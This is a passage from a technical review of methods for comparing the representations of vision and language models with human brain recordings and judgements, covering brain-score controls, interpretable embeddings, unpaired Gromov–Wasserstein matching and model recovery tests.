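4. Its score reaches a set fraction of the reliability of the brain recordings themselves.

The controls include random features, activations shifted in time and activations for text with the words in a different order. For the first test, the margin is

Δ = s_model − max(s_nuisance, s_control 1, s_control 2, …),

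where s is the score on held-out data. The result must also hold across participants and runs. None of the 146 combinations in the final analysis passed any of the four tests, and Jia classified all of them as "control-explained".

Jia also ran positive controls to show that the procedure could detect a real signal. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four tests. The recordings contained reliable responses to the timing of words and, where the audio was available, to the loudness of speech. When Jia used one brain recording in place of the model, it passed the second test on all nine summary measures in the Brain Treebank dataset, but on none of them in the Podcast ECoG dataset.

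These checks don't show that a weak but real language signal could pass every test, because only the artificial data did. The failure in Podcast ECoG suggests that even another human brain may fail the second test. The first test is also hard to pass, because the highest of several noisy control scores will often be high by chance. Jia tried other ways of combining the controls and still found no combination that passed every test.

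The most serious limitation is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons between models and controls had a positive raw correlation with the brain data. The other 379 had no successful prediction for a control to explain. The analysis therefore failed to reproduce the basic effect that many other studies report, possibly because of the models, the recordings or the processing.

L-PACT's coverage is also narrow. Of the 146 combinations, 134 came from one magnetoencephalography dataset, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. L-PACT usefully shows how many ways a score can mislead, but its negative result is weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

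### Results that survive some of the controls

Hadidi and colleagues don't claim that all brain scores are spurious. When they held out whole blocks, models that use context still predicted the recordings better than static embeddings in all three datasets. They also note that studies with longer, more natural stories and larger samples often find that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores.

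Yang and colleagues' study avoids leakage by holding out entire runs. Multilingual BERT still predicted activity well above chance in many of the same regions in all three languages. However, the scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex, where word rate is an obvious alternative explanation. A baseline using only word rate would show how much of the effect it explains.

Their more detailed results don't support the usual explanations of why language models predict the brain. If the model processed language in the same stages as the brain, later layers should best predict regions that handle more abstract information. But for most pairs of layers, prediction accuracy differed significantly in few regions, and the layer that best predicted each region followed no consistent pattern across languages.

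The researchers also compared the brain scores with each layer's surprisal and intrinsic dimension, but neither varied across layers the way the brain scores did. Surprisal is −log p(word), so it is low when the model assigns the actual word a high probability. It fell steadily through the model and dropped sharply at the last layer. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in, and a low value suggests that the layer has compressed its information. It peaked at layer 10.

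This counts against prediction and compression as explanations of the differences between layers, though the surprisal test has a weakness. The researchers calculated surprisal at every layer with the output stage that BERT had learned for its last layer, so part of the final drop may come from the mismatch between that stage and the earlier layers.

Context made some difference. In English, BERT's last layer explained variance that its context-free input layer didn't in 46 of the 416 regions, and the reverse was true in none. But FastText, a separate set of static word embeddings, predicted the brain recordings as well as multilingual BERT or better in all three languages. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the score comes from information about word meanings that every layer preserves. On this view, the model and the brain share some information but don't necessarily compute it in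 the same way.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, report a result that is harder to attribute to simple confounds. They used the same recordings, averaged over the speakers of each language, and also tested on whole held-out runs. They followed one model, OLMo-2 7B, through ten stages of its training instead of comparing different models.

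Early in training, the model predicted activity in the two hemispheres about equally well. After about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it predicted the left clearly better than the right. At about the same point, it began to assign a higher probability to "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and to write well-formed sentences. Its progress on arithmetic, matching brackets and reasoning came at different times.

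Two models from another family, Pythia, showed the same pattern. OLMo-2 learned French and Chinese grammar later than English grammar, and the left-right difference in those languages also appeared later. Sentence length and position can't easily explain this, since even an untrained network can encode both. The evidence is still only that the two changes happen at about the same time, based on one averaged brain per language, and the model may have acquired other abilities at the same stage. But the matching delays in French and Chinese make coincidence less likely.

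*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reduced how well models' activations predict brain recordings (their "brain alignment") while trying to preserve their general ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept their brain alignment, and models trained for more alignment did better than the controls. This suggests that the information behind brain alignment is useful for language. But that information could be fairly simple, such as word meanings, and the models could use it differently from the brain.

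### Controls for a language encoding study

Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about language from a brain score should:

- Hold out whole runs, passages or stories, and state how they divided the data.
- Fit position, word rate, sound and static word embeddings alongside the model, with a separate penalty for each group, and report what the model adds.
- Run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and on random features of the same number and smoothness.
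- Choose the layer, the penalty and the method of combining words without using the test data, and check that the ranking of models doesn't depend on one method.
- Report raw scores next to normalised ones, with the uncertainty of the noise ceiling.
- Include a positive control about as weak as the expected effect, since a strong planted signal says little about sensitivity.
- Repeat the analysis on recordings with different texts, where position and content are less likely to go together in the same way.

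## Comparing the dimensions that people and models use on the same task

When a researcher fits a map from a model to human data, some of the agreement comes from the map. One way to avoid this is to give the model the same task as the human participants, infer latents from each set of answers by the same method, and then look for matches between the model's latents and the human ones. This method doesn't use the human data to infer the model's latents, so that data can't make them more similar to the human latents.

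This approach also gives more detail than a single score. For example, a researcher might find that a model has a dimension that closely matches the human dimension "made of metal" but none that closely matches "valuable".

### What the shared method contributes

Two sets of dimensions can look alike because the same method produced both. SPoSE and VICE produce sparse, non-negative dimensions that tend to correspond to groups of objects. In almost any sensible comparison of photographs, cows are closer to sheep than to lorries, so either method will probably find something like an "animal" dimension.

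People name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values, which can hide differences between human and network dimensions. Suppose that a set of 100 objects contains 18 furry animals, two animals without fur, two furry things that aren't animals (a fur coat and a rug) and 78 other things. A human dimension is 1 for the animals and 0 for everything else, while a network's dimension is 1 for the furry things and 0 for everything else. The two dimensions share 18 of their 20 top objects, so readers would probably call both "animal". Their correlation is 0.88, and they differ on only four objects, which are the only evidence that the network's dimension is about fur.

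Labelling also favours the human dimensions, because a network's dimension could follow a consistent visual pattern that people have no word for, and readers would then call it uninterpretable.

### A vision network's odd-one-out choices

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people with the image classifier VGG-16 in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024). VGG-16 can't follow instructions, so they simulated its choices. For each triplet of images, they calculated the inner product of each pair's activations in the penultimate layer and chose the pair with the highest value as the most similar.

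VICE found 70 dimensions in 20 million simulated choices and 68 in the 4.7 million human choices. The simulated choices were among 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object.

Twelve people then labelled the network's dimensions. For each dimension they saw 30 images, some with the highest values and others from further down the ranking, which showed its range better than the top images alone. The human dimensions kept their labels from an earlier study. Two experts who didn't know which system a dimension came from rated each one as mainly visual (such as "round"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of the ratings, and a third rater resolved the rest.

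The human dimensions were mainly semantic, whereas most of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

To check the ratings, the researchers tried to predict each dimension from a word embedding trained only on text. As expected, the embedding predicted semantic dimensions better than visual ones. For the human dimensions, prediction quality separated the two types with up to 90% accuracy. The ratings therefore reflect more than the experts' opinions, although this check left out the mixed and unclear dimensions.

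The set-up may still have contributed to the difference. People saw only one photograph of each object, so the human dimensions, unlike the network's, can't describe how photographs of the same object vary. The simulated choices also depend on raw inner products, which give little weight to some relevant information that a linear map can recover. The visual bias is therefore best understood as a bias in what dominates the network's similarities.

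### Where matching dimensions diverged

Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the labels given to the network's dimensions were accurate. They fitted a ridge regression from the 4,096 activations to the 70 dimensions so that they could calculate values for new images. They then made heat maps of the image regions that raised a dimension's value, generated images to maximise it, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results largely supported the labels.

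The direct comparison with people was less favourable. When each human dimension was paired with its most strongly correlated network dimension, the highest correlations were about 0.80 and the rest declined gradually. The researchers also looked for images with a high value on one dimension of a pair and a low value on the other. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included objects that were not string-like, possibly because they were thin and curved.

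The earlier tests could easily miss this. A heat map may correctly highlight the dog in a photograph even if the same dimension also responds to cages. Finding the error requires images on which the two systems disagree.

The researchers also estimated which dimension mattered most to each choice by removing one dimension at a time from the embedding and recalculating the choice probabilities. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same object even though different dimensions mattered most to their choices.

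Two facts suggest that the shared constraints, sparsity and non-negativity, didn't produce these findings. The researchers repeated the fit from 32 random starting points and used the most reproducible embedding. Also, dimensions that the raters couldn't interpret accounted for 8.0% of VGG-16's embedding but only 3.8% of the human one, so the constraints don't guarantee equally readable dimensions.

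### Language and multimodal models as participants

Models that follow instructions can answer odd-one-out questions directly, so researchers don't have to assume a choice rule. Du and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements about the THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They fitted 66 dimensions to the models' judgements, the same number as in the human embedding. The dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects into categories much as the human ones did.

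Predicting human behaviour in a different task is a stronger test of a model's latents than interpretability. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and an ordinary classifier, they used distances between activations instead. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of similarities into eight dimensions, then aligned these with eight human dimensions using a Procrustes analysis that also allowed each dimension to change scale.

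They then used the unaligned coordinates to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. In Nosofsky's model of categorisation, the similarity of two rocks is exp(−cd), where d is the distance between them and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability of assigning a rock to a category rises with the rock's total similarity to that category's known examples. The simplest version has only three adjustable numbers, so fitting them can do little to compensate for bad coordinates.

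| Source of the coordinates | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variation in human categorisation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 0.54 | 55.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average correlation with the human dimensions but predicted categorisation much less well than GPT-4o. A closer match to the human dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of behaviour.

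GPT-4o's coordinates predicted the participants' answers better than coordinates from human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model provides a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But the categories were real rock types, which the participants had learned. GPT-4o may have recognised these types and rated rocks of the same type as more similar, which would help its coordinates predict the participants' correct answers.

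GPT-4o's correlation with the human red–green dimension also depended on the number of dimensions, rising from 0.32 with eight to 0.80 with ten. Information about colour may have been spread across the extra dimensions, but they also gave the alignment more freedom to fit.

### Scoring 77 language models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, applied the approach to 77 open-weight models. They used answers rather than activations because there is no general way to identify comparable parts of different models. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" about 128 THINGS objects. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional embedding, aligned it to the human embedding with a Procrustes transformation, and measured how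 much of the human embedding's variance it explained.

Scores ranged from 0.025 to 0.492, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored highest. Even unrelated embeddings would score above zero, because the alignment uses the same 128 objects as the score. For two sets of random coordinates that vary equally in all 30 dimensions, the average score would be about 0.17. It would be lower for embeddings dominated by a few dimensions, but scores near 0.1 may still be little better than chance.

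Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.143 without it and 0.460 with it. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's. It may also raise scores simply by helping models do the task. A base model could represent the objects much as its tuned version does but answer erratically, and its embedding would then be mostly noise. The scores correlate at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction-following, which fits this explanation.

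General ability wasn't enough for a close match to the human embedding. Across the open models, match scores correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, which reportedly scored 90.9 on that benchmark, matched the human embedding less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText's static word embeddings also matched well, although FastText is far smaller than any of the language models. Much of the match score may therefore depend on fairly simple information about word meanings, as with some of the brain scores.

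The task also differed slightly between models and people. The models read words and compared two options with a reference, whereas people saw photographs and picked the odd one out. A model could therefore score lower for not using a colour that was visible only in the photograph. The fitting methods differed too, so Studdiford and colleagues applied both to the same human judgements of 77 concepts. The resulting embeddings were almost identical (R² = 0.99), which rules out a large effect of the fitting method but not of the pictures or the question. Their main findings also held for 213 emotion words, so they don't depend on the choice of concrete objects.

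The method used for the models leaves the axes arbitrary, so the study ranks models without showing which of their dimensions are human-like.

### Extracting dimensions from any table of similarities

SPoSE and VICE need odd-one-out choices, which brain recordings don't provide and which researchers have to simulate for a vision network. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, start from a table of similarities instead. Their method, SRF, looks for a table W of non-negative coordinates, with one row per item, such that

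S ≈ WWᵀ.

S can come from either system. For odd-one-out data, the similarity of two items is

(c + 1) / (m + 2),

where m is the number of triplets in which both appeared and c is the number in which people left them together. A pair that appeared eight times and stayed together six times has a similarity of 0.7. For activations that are never negative, SRF can use inner products. For other activations or brain recordings, it uses

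exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which falls towards zero as the distance grows. The value of σ sets how quickly it falls, so researchers still have to decide which differences matter.

The fit minimises the squared error over the pairs with data and ignores the others. To choose the number of dimensions, the researchers hide some similarities and see how many dimensions predict them best. Hiding only a few entries in a nearly complete table makes this test too easy and favours too many dimensions, because similarities constrain one another. For example, if a dog is very similar to a wolf, the dog's similarity to a spoon roughly predicts the wolf's. SRF therefore uses only a sparse selection of the similarities for the fit in each test.

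The researchers warn that surplus dimensions may look meaningful even when they reflect only noise, so a convincing label is not evidence that a dimension is real.

In simulations, SRF recovered the known dimensions well unless they overlapped heavily. On real data, repeating the fit 30 times from random starting points gave an average reliability above 0.82 for every dataset. For a dataset of word associations, the dimensions also predicted other people's ratings of the words, which were not used to find the dimensions. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness.

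SRF also lets researchers test one concept at a time. To test for animacy, RSA compares a table based on animacy with the whole table of similarities, where size, colour and other properties act as noise. SRF separates the dimensions, then tests the one that best matches animacy. In simulations, SRF detected the planted properties at higher noise levels than RSA did.

For now, SRF analyses each system separately, so researchers must match the dimensions afterwards. A method that fitted both together could estimate which dimensions they share, but it would need safeguards against making the systems look more alike than they are.

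### Matching sparse autoencoder features to voxels

A sparse autoencoder provides another set of model dimensions without using human data. It converts a layer's activations a into a longer list of features z and tries to reconstruct the activations from them:

z = max(0, Wa + b), â = Wᵀz.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + α Σ|zₖ|. The second term keeps most features at zero for any one image.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained autoencoders on every layer of six vision networks, with 16 features for each unit. They compared the features with fMRI responses from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each voxel, they picked the feature whose values across the photographs had the highest cosine similarity to the voxel's responses. They had standardised both, so this measure was equivalent to a correlation.

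The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average over voxels and people was only 0.24, even with the best feature from any network. At 0.24, a feature accounts for about 6% of the variation in a voxel's responses.

Picking the best of so many features raises the score by chance, but probably not by much. A 12-layer network with 768 units per layer produces about 147,000 features. With 9,000 photographs, the best of that many unrelated features would correlate with a voxel at about 0.05. The bigger problem is that many features may fit a voxel almost equally well, because properties occur together in photographs. A voxel that responds to faces might match a feature for clothing, since most clothed people have visible faces.

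Mao and colleagues checked the matches against brain areas whose preferences other researchers had already established. Features matched to areas that prefer faces, bodies, scenes, words or food responded most strongly to images of those things. This is better evidence than labels invented for the features afterwards. But the test is coarse, and a feature could pass it by responding to almost anything that usually appears alongside a face.

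## Maps found without being told which items correspond

To fit a representation map, researchers normally have to specify which row of activations and which row of human data belong to the same photograph. RSA doesn't fit a map, but it needs the same pairing to line up the two tables of distances. An unpaired method takes the two tables without item labels and infers which items correspond. Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

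A good result from an unpaired method is stronger evidence that the two systems are similar than a good result from a flexible paired map. The paired map may fit well partly because it was given the correct match for every item in the fitting data. An unpaired method isn't given these matches, so it can recover them only if the items' distances to one another are distinctive and similar in both systems. A good result is also unlikely to be luck, because a random one-to-one matching gets one item right on average, however many items there are. With 93 items, the chance level is 1.1%.

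### Matching by distances alone

The usual method is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for a matching that preserves distances, so that two items that are close together in one system match two items that are close together in the other. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second, the method minimises

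Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l. Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that the plan assigns to item k. As in soft matching, the items on each side have equal weights that add up to 1. But soft matching compares responses across the two systems, whereas this method only compares distances within each.

The table gives an invented example with four items. The human items have names, and the model's are just P, Q, R and S.

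| Human pair | Distance | Model pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf–dog | 1 | P–Q | 4 |
| Wolf–sheep | 3 | P–R | 7 |
| Wolf–bus | 7 | P–S | 6 |
| Dog–sheep | 2 | Q–R | 3 |
| Dog–bus | 6 | Q–S | 2 |
| Sheep–bus | 4 | R–S | 1 |

Only one pair on each side has a distance of 1, so R and S must be the wolf and the dog. P is 7 from R and 6 from S, just as the bus is 7 from the wolf and 6 from the dog. P is therefore the bus, R the wolf, S the dog and Q the sheep, and this matching has an error of zero. Swapping the wolf and the dog would raise the error to 0.5, and swapping the wolf and the bus would raise it to 6.5. Because swapping similar items raises the error only slightly, a small amount of noise is enough to cause such a mistake.

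The mouse, horse, thimble and bus from the first example are harder to match. If they are described by whether they are animals and whether they are large, they form the corners of a square, with four distances of 1 and two of √2. Turning or reflecting a square doesn't change its distances, so 8 of the 24 possible matchings have zero error. One of these matches every item with its opposite, the mouse with the bus and the horse with the thimble. Picking one of the eight at random gets one item in four right on average, which is no better than guessing, even if the two systems are identical. A low matching rate can therefore come from symmetry as well as from a real difference between the systems.

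Larger sets also make the search difficult, because 93 items can be matched in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways. The algorithm starts from a random plan and improves it step by step, usually with an extra term that favours spread-out plans and makes the search smoother. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so researchers run the search hundreds of times and keep the plan with the lowest error, though a better one may still exist.

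### Colour similarity in people and language models

Paired methods can't test whether one person's red might be another's blue, because they match red with red from the start. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared people's colour similarities without matching the colours in advance. They collected online similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, mostly red–green colour blindness. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled people into random groups of 128 and inferred one set of colour coordinates for each group. They did this 20 times for each type of comparison.

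The algorithm matched on average 51% of the colours correctly between two groups with typical vision, and 57% between two groups with atypical vision. It matched only 3.8% between a typical and an atypical group, close to the chance level of 1.1%. Most errors between typical groups were near misses, since the right colour was among the five most likely matches 94% of the time.

A correlation would have made the difference between typical and atypical vision look much smaller. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues show in detail, the two groups' distances correlated at 0.66. Reds and greens were close together in the atypical group's coordinates, but much of the overall arrangement was the same. The researchers also simulated many pairs of structures. The distances in every pair correlated at about 0.7, but matching rates ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

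*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old. The models received each colour as a hex code, the six-character code used on web pages, and rated every pair from 0 to 7. For comparison, the researchers also calculated distances in two standard colour systems, RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB, which is designed to approximate how different two colours look. The table compares each set of distances with the ratings of people with typical vision.

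| | Rank correlation | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with atypical vision | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB correlated with people's ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, but it had a lower matching rate. So neither model can simply have calculated distances in one of these two systems.

GPT-4's 91.4% is also well above the 51% between groups of people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more like people than they are like one another, because the tables in the comparison between people were much noisier. A group of 128 people provides fewer than five ratings per pair of colours, while the comparison with GPT-4 averaged the ratings of all 426 people, or up to 16 per pair.

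### Objects and emotions

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used model activations, which neither colour study did. They matched human similarities for the 1,854 THINGS objects, calculated from a SPoSE embedding, with distances between the objects' final-layer activations in 24 trained vision networks. A random matching would get about 0.05% of the objects right.

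Three of the eight CLIP networks reached about 20%, and some networks trained on category labels reached about 10%. None of the five self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels or captions, did better than chance. RSA correlations differed little between these groups. They were about 0.4 for most of the self-supervised networks and for those trained on labels, and about 0.5 for CLIP.

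Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is critical for a fine-grained match with people. Labels and captions may instead help because they train a network to separate kinds of object, which the matching task also requires. Like RSA, the method can also produce a poor match for a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions.

The other five CLIP networks mostly scored at chance, so the pattern is less consistent than the averages suggest. The researchers therefore also reported the plan with the most correct matches from each network's 500 runs. On this measure, most networks trained with labels or captions reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.46%. But choosing a plan this way requires knowing the correct matches, so the result is no longer fully unpaired. These results also mean that, for many of these networks, the search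 found a partly correct plan but also a less accurate one with a lower error, so the distances themselves favoured the wrong plan.

Two systems can also match on broad groups without matching on individual items. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared people's emotional responses to 550 videos with those predicted by Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model.

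| | Two groups of people | People and Gemini | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | 0.86 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Correct video | 16.4% | 2.4% | 1.0–1.2% |
| Correct category (of 10) | 66.2% | 50.5% | 17.3–19.4% |

Gemini did worst on videos that depend on context. In one clip from a second dataset, a person on a sled narrowly avoids a car. Viewers mostly reported relief, but Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement.

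### Matching one brain to another

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that separately trained neural networks converge on similar representations. Jha and colleagues proposed a stronger version, that this shared structure is enough to translate between networks without paired data. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested the stronger version in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, using fMRI recordings of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, with up to three viewings per photograph.

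The colour studies had removed the labels but kept the same 93 items on both sides. Here, the researchers fitted the maps using only photographs that were unique to each person, so there were no true pairs to find. The procedure had three steps:

1. For each person separately, they learned an embedding in which repeated viewings of the same photograph gave similar coordinates.
2. For each pair of people, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and matched the clusters by their similarities to one another. They used these matches to guess which responses corresponded, fitted a rotation to the guesses, and then repeatedly improved both.
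3. They adjusted the rotations to be consistent with one another, which gave each person a single rotation into a shared space.

The test used 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. For each photograph, the researchers took one person's response and looked for the closest response from another person. The closest response belonged to the same photograph 78% of the time after the second step and 82% after the third, compared with 0.2% by chance. A rotation fitted to paired photographs reached 88%, so knowing the pairs improved accuracy fairly little.

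The result depends heavily on the first step, learning the embeddings. Gromov–Wasserstein matching found the right photograph 46.5% of the time with the learned embeddings, but only 1.1% of the time with fMRI responses reduced only by principal component analysis. Each person's embedding came from the same architecture and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of these choices from that of the brain data. The shared space still retains information about the original recordings. Predicting a person's voxel responses from someone else's embedding was about 81% as accurate, measured by correlation, as predicting them from the person's own.

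They compared models and brains using paired data, fitting maps from the final layers of four networks to each person's embedding on the photographs that person had seen. They tested the maps on the same 515 photographs. A semi-orthogonal map is a rotation that allows the two sides to have different numbers of dimensions. The table gives the share of photographs for which the closest response was the right one.

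| | Rotation or semi-orthogonal map | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Brain to brain, unpaired | 0.82 | – |
| Brain to brain, paired | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Best model to brain, paired | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The two model scores come from different networks. An image classifier performed best with the semi-orthogonal map, and DINOv2, a self-supervised network, performed best with ridge regression.

Between brains, ridge regression barely improves on a rotation, but it raises DINOv2's score from 0.24 to 0.51. This suggests that DINOv2 contains much of the relevant information but in different proportions. Noise in the recordings can't easily explain why models score lower, because the comparison between brains has noise on both sides. However, the brains had an advantage because their embeddings came from the same kind of encoder, and an earlier layer of the models might have fit better.

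### Using a few known pairs

Knowing a few correct pairs can resolve the ambiguity that symmetry creates. In the square example, knowing the mouse's match reduces the eight perfect matchings to two, and knowing the horse's match as well leaves only the correct one.

Relative representations use such known items, called anchors, to describe all the others. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace an item's activations x with its similarities to m anchors:

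r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ)),

where a₁ to aₘ are the anchors' activations in the same network and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves these numbers unchanged. If two networks differ only in those ways, they give every item the same description, and no one has to fit a map. Shifting all the activations or reweighting individual features does change the numbers.

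Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 words that both contained. They chose 300 words at random as anchors. The original vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01, while the relative versions averaged 0.86. With the relative versions, a word's nearest neighbour in the other set was usually the word itself.

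This is weaker evidence than a fully unpaired match, because the researcher supplies some of the correspondence. But the 300 anchors were only 1.5% of the words, and the method had no adjustable weights that could produce the agreement.

*Towards the Use of Relative Representations for Lower-Dimensional, Interpretable Model-to-Brain Mappings* (Keller, Konkle and Conwell, 2024) applied the idea to 60 vision models and fMRI recordings. With only 100 random anchors, the models were about as similar to the brain as with all their features, particularly in later visual areas. On one measure, even using 10 anchors made little difference. But converting the fMRI responses in the same way significantly lowered the scores, so the researchers converted only the models' features. The result shows that a few comparisons can summarise a model's features, but it doesn't show that items have the same relative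 description in models and brains.

### Explanations of a successful match

A high unpaired matching rate is good evidence that two systems have similar relational structure, but the same relations can hold between different things. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that two people could experience every colour differently and still have the same structure of colour experience. The colour results count against a simpler possibility, that everyone has the same set of colour experiences but some people experience red when they look at something blue. In that case, if the structure has no symmetry, the algorithm would match one group's red with the other's blue. Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and give the match with language models as a reason for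 caution.

A match also doesn't show how GPT-4 produces its ratings. The prompt mentioned people describing colours by their hex codes, so GPT-4 could have matched human ratings by imitating them. It could have learned to do this from text, without processing colour the way people do. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour resemble people's, and suggest testing this on its embeddings, which they could not access.

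The shared structure might also come from the stimuli. Two cameras that recorded the same 93 colours would produce the same table of distances, and an algorithm could match them without either camera representing colour as people do. The low matching rates for RGB and LAB make this explanation less likely for the colour results, though another physical description of the colours might match better.

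Broad groups such as food, sport and animals can't fully explain the match for the brain recordings. If the 515 photographs fell into 20 groups and the maps recovered only the group, the right photograph would come first about 4% of the time. But finer visual properties, such as the position and outline of the main object, could still account for much of the match, just as word rate can account for a high brain score in language. Running the same unpaired procedure between a brain and a set of simple image features could test this.

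## Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Suppose one vision network predicts people's odd-one-out choices better than 19 others. To conclude that it represents objects most like people do, researchers must assume that the comparison would rank any of the 20 networks first if it represented objects the way people do. They can't check this assumption on people, because nobody knows how people represent objects, but they can check it on artificial data.

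In a model recovery test, the researcher picks one of the models, uses it to generate answers, and analyses those answers as if they came from people. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which the researcher correctly identifies the model that generated the data. Testing on held-out images doesn't guarantee a high recovery rate. In the earlier example of two models that differed only in their weights for greenness and animacy, fitting a new weight for each feature made their predictions identical for every object, including those in held-out images.

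### Known networks in place of the brain

Doubts about whether the best-fitting model is the right one grew out of cases where different models fit about equally well. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared 15 vision networks with recordings from four areas of the macaque visual cortex. Some were convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, and others were transformers, which can relate any part to any other. In three of the areas, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, the earliest area, where networks with built-in properties of V1 neurons did best.

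In a well-known 2024 study, Conwell and colleagues made a large comparison of vision networks with brain data. Avitan and Golan, in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), cite it as reporting that qualitatively different networks performed indistinguishably under flexible maps.

Such ties might reflect a real similarity between the models, if most of each model's score comes from dimensions they share. Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that networks with different architectures, tasks and training images learn many of the same dimensions, and that these shared dimensions are the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

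Alternatively, the networks may differ in important ways that the method misses. To test this, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a known network. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and used ridge regression to predict their responses from six candidate networks with different architectures. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but was usually trained from different starting weights. The recordings contained no noise, so the right architecture should have been easy to identify.

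The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of three of the networks, a different one did. In one case, the best predictor of ResNet18 was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections (loops that feed a layer's output back into it). A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has such loops. Centered kernel alignment, which doesn't fit a map, ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

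Han and colleagues then removed the target's exact architecture from the candidates and tested whether the scores could identify its family. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. When the target was ResNet34, a convolutional network, regression scores did not differ significantly between the two families for 6 of its 18 layers. Centered kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly for 7 layers.

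The architectures were easier to identify from realistic images than from textures and noise. But the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

### Recovering the source of simulated judgements

People's answers are much noisier than a network's activations. Avitan and Golan therefore designed a recovery test with a realistic amount of disagreement:

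1. They fitted a full linear map from each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS.
2. They adjusted each fitted network's temperature until its most likely answer had an average probability of 67.8%, which matches the human noise ceiling.
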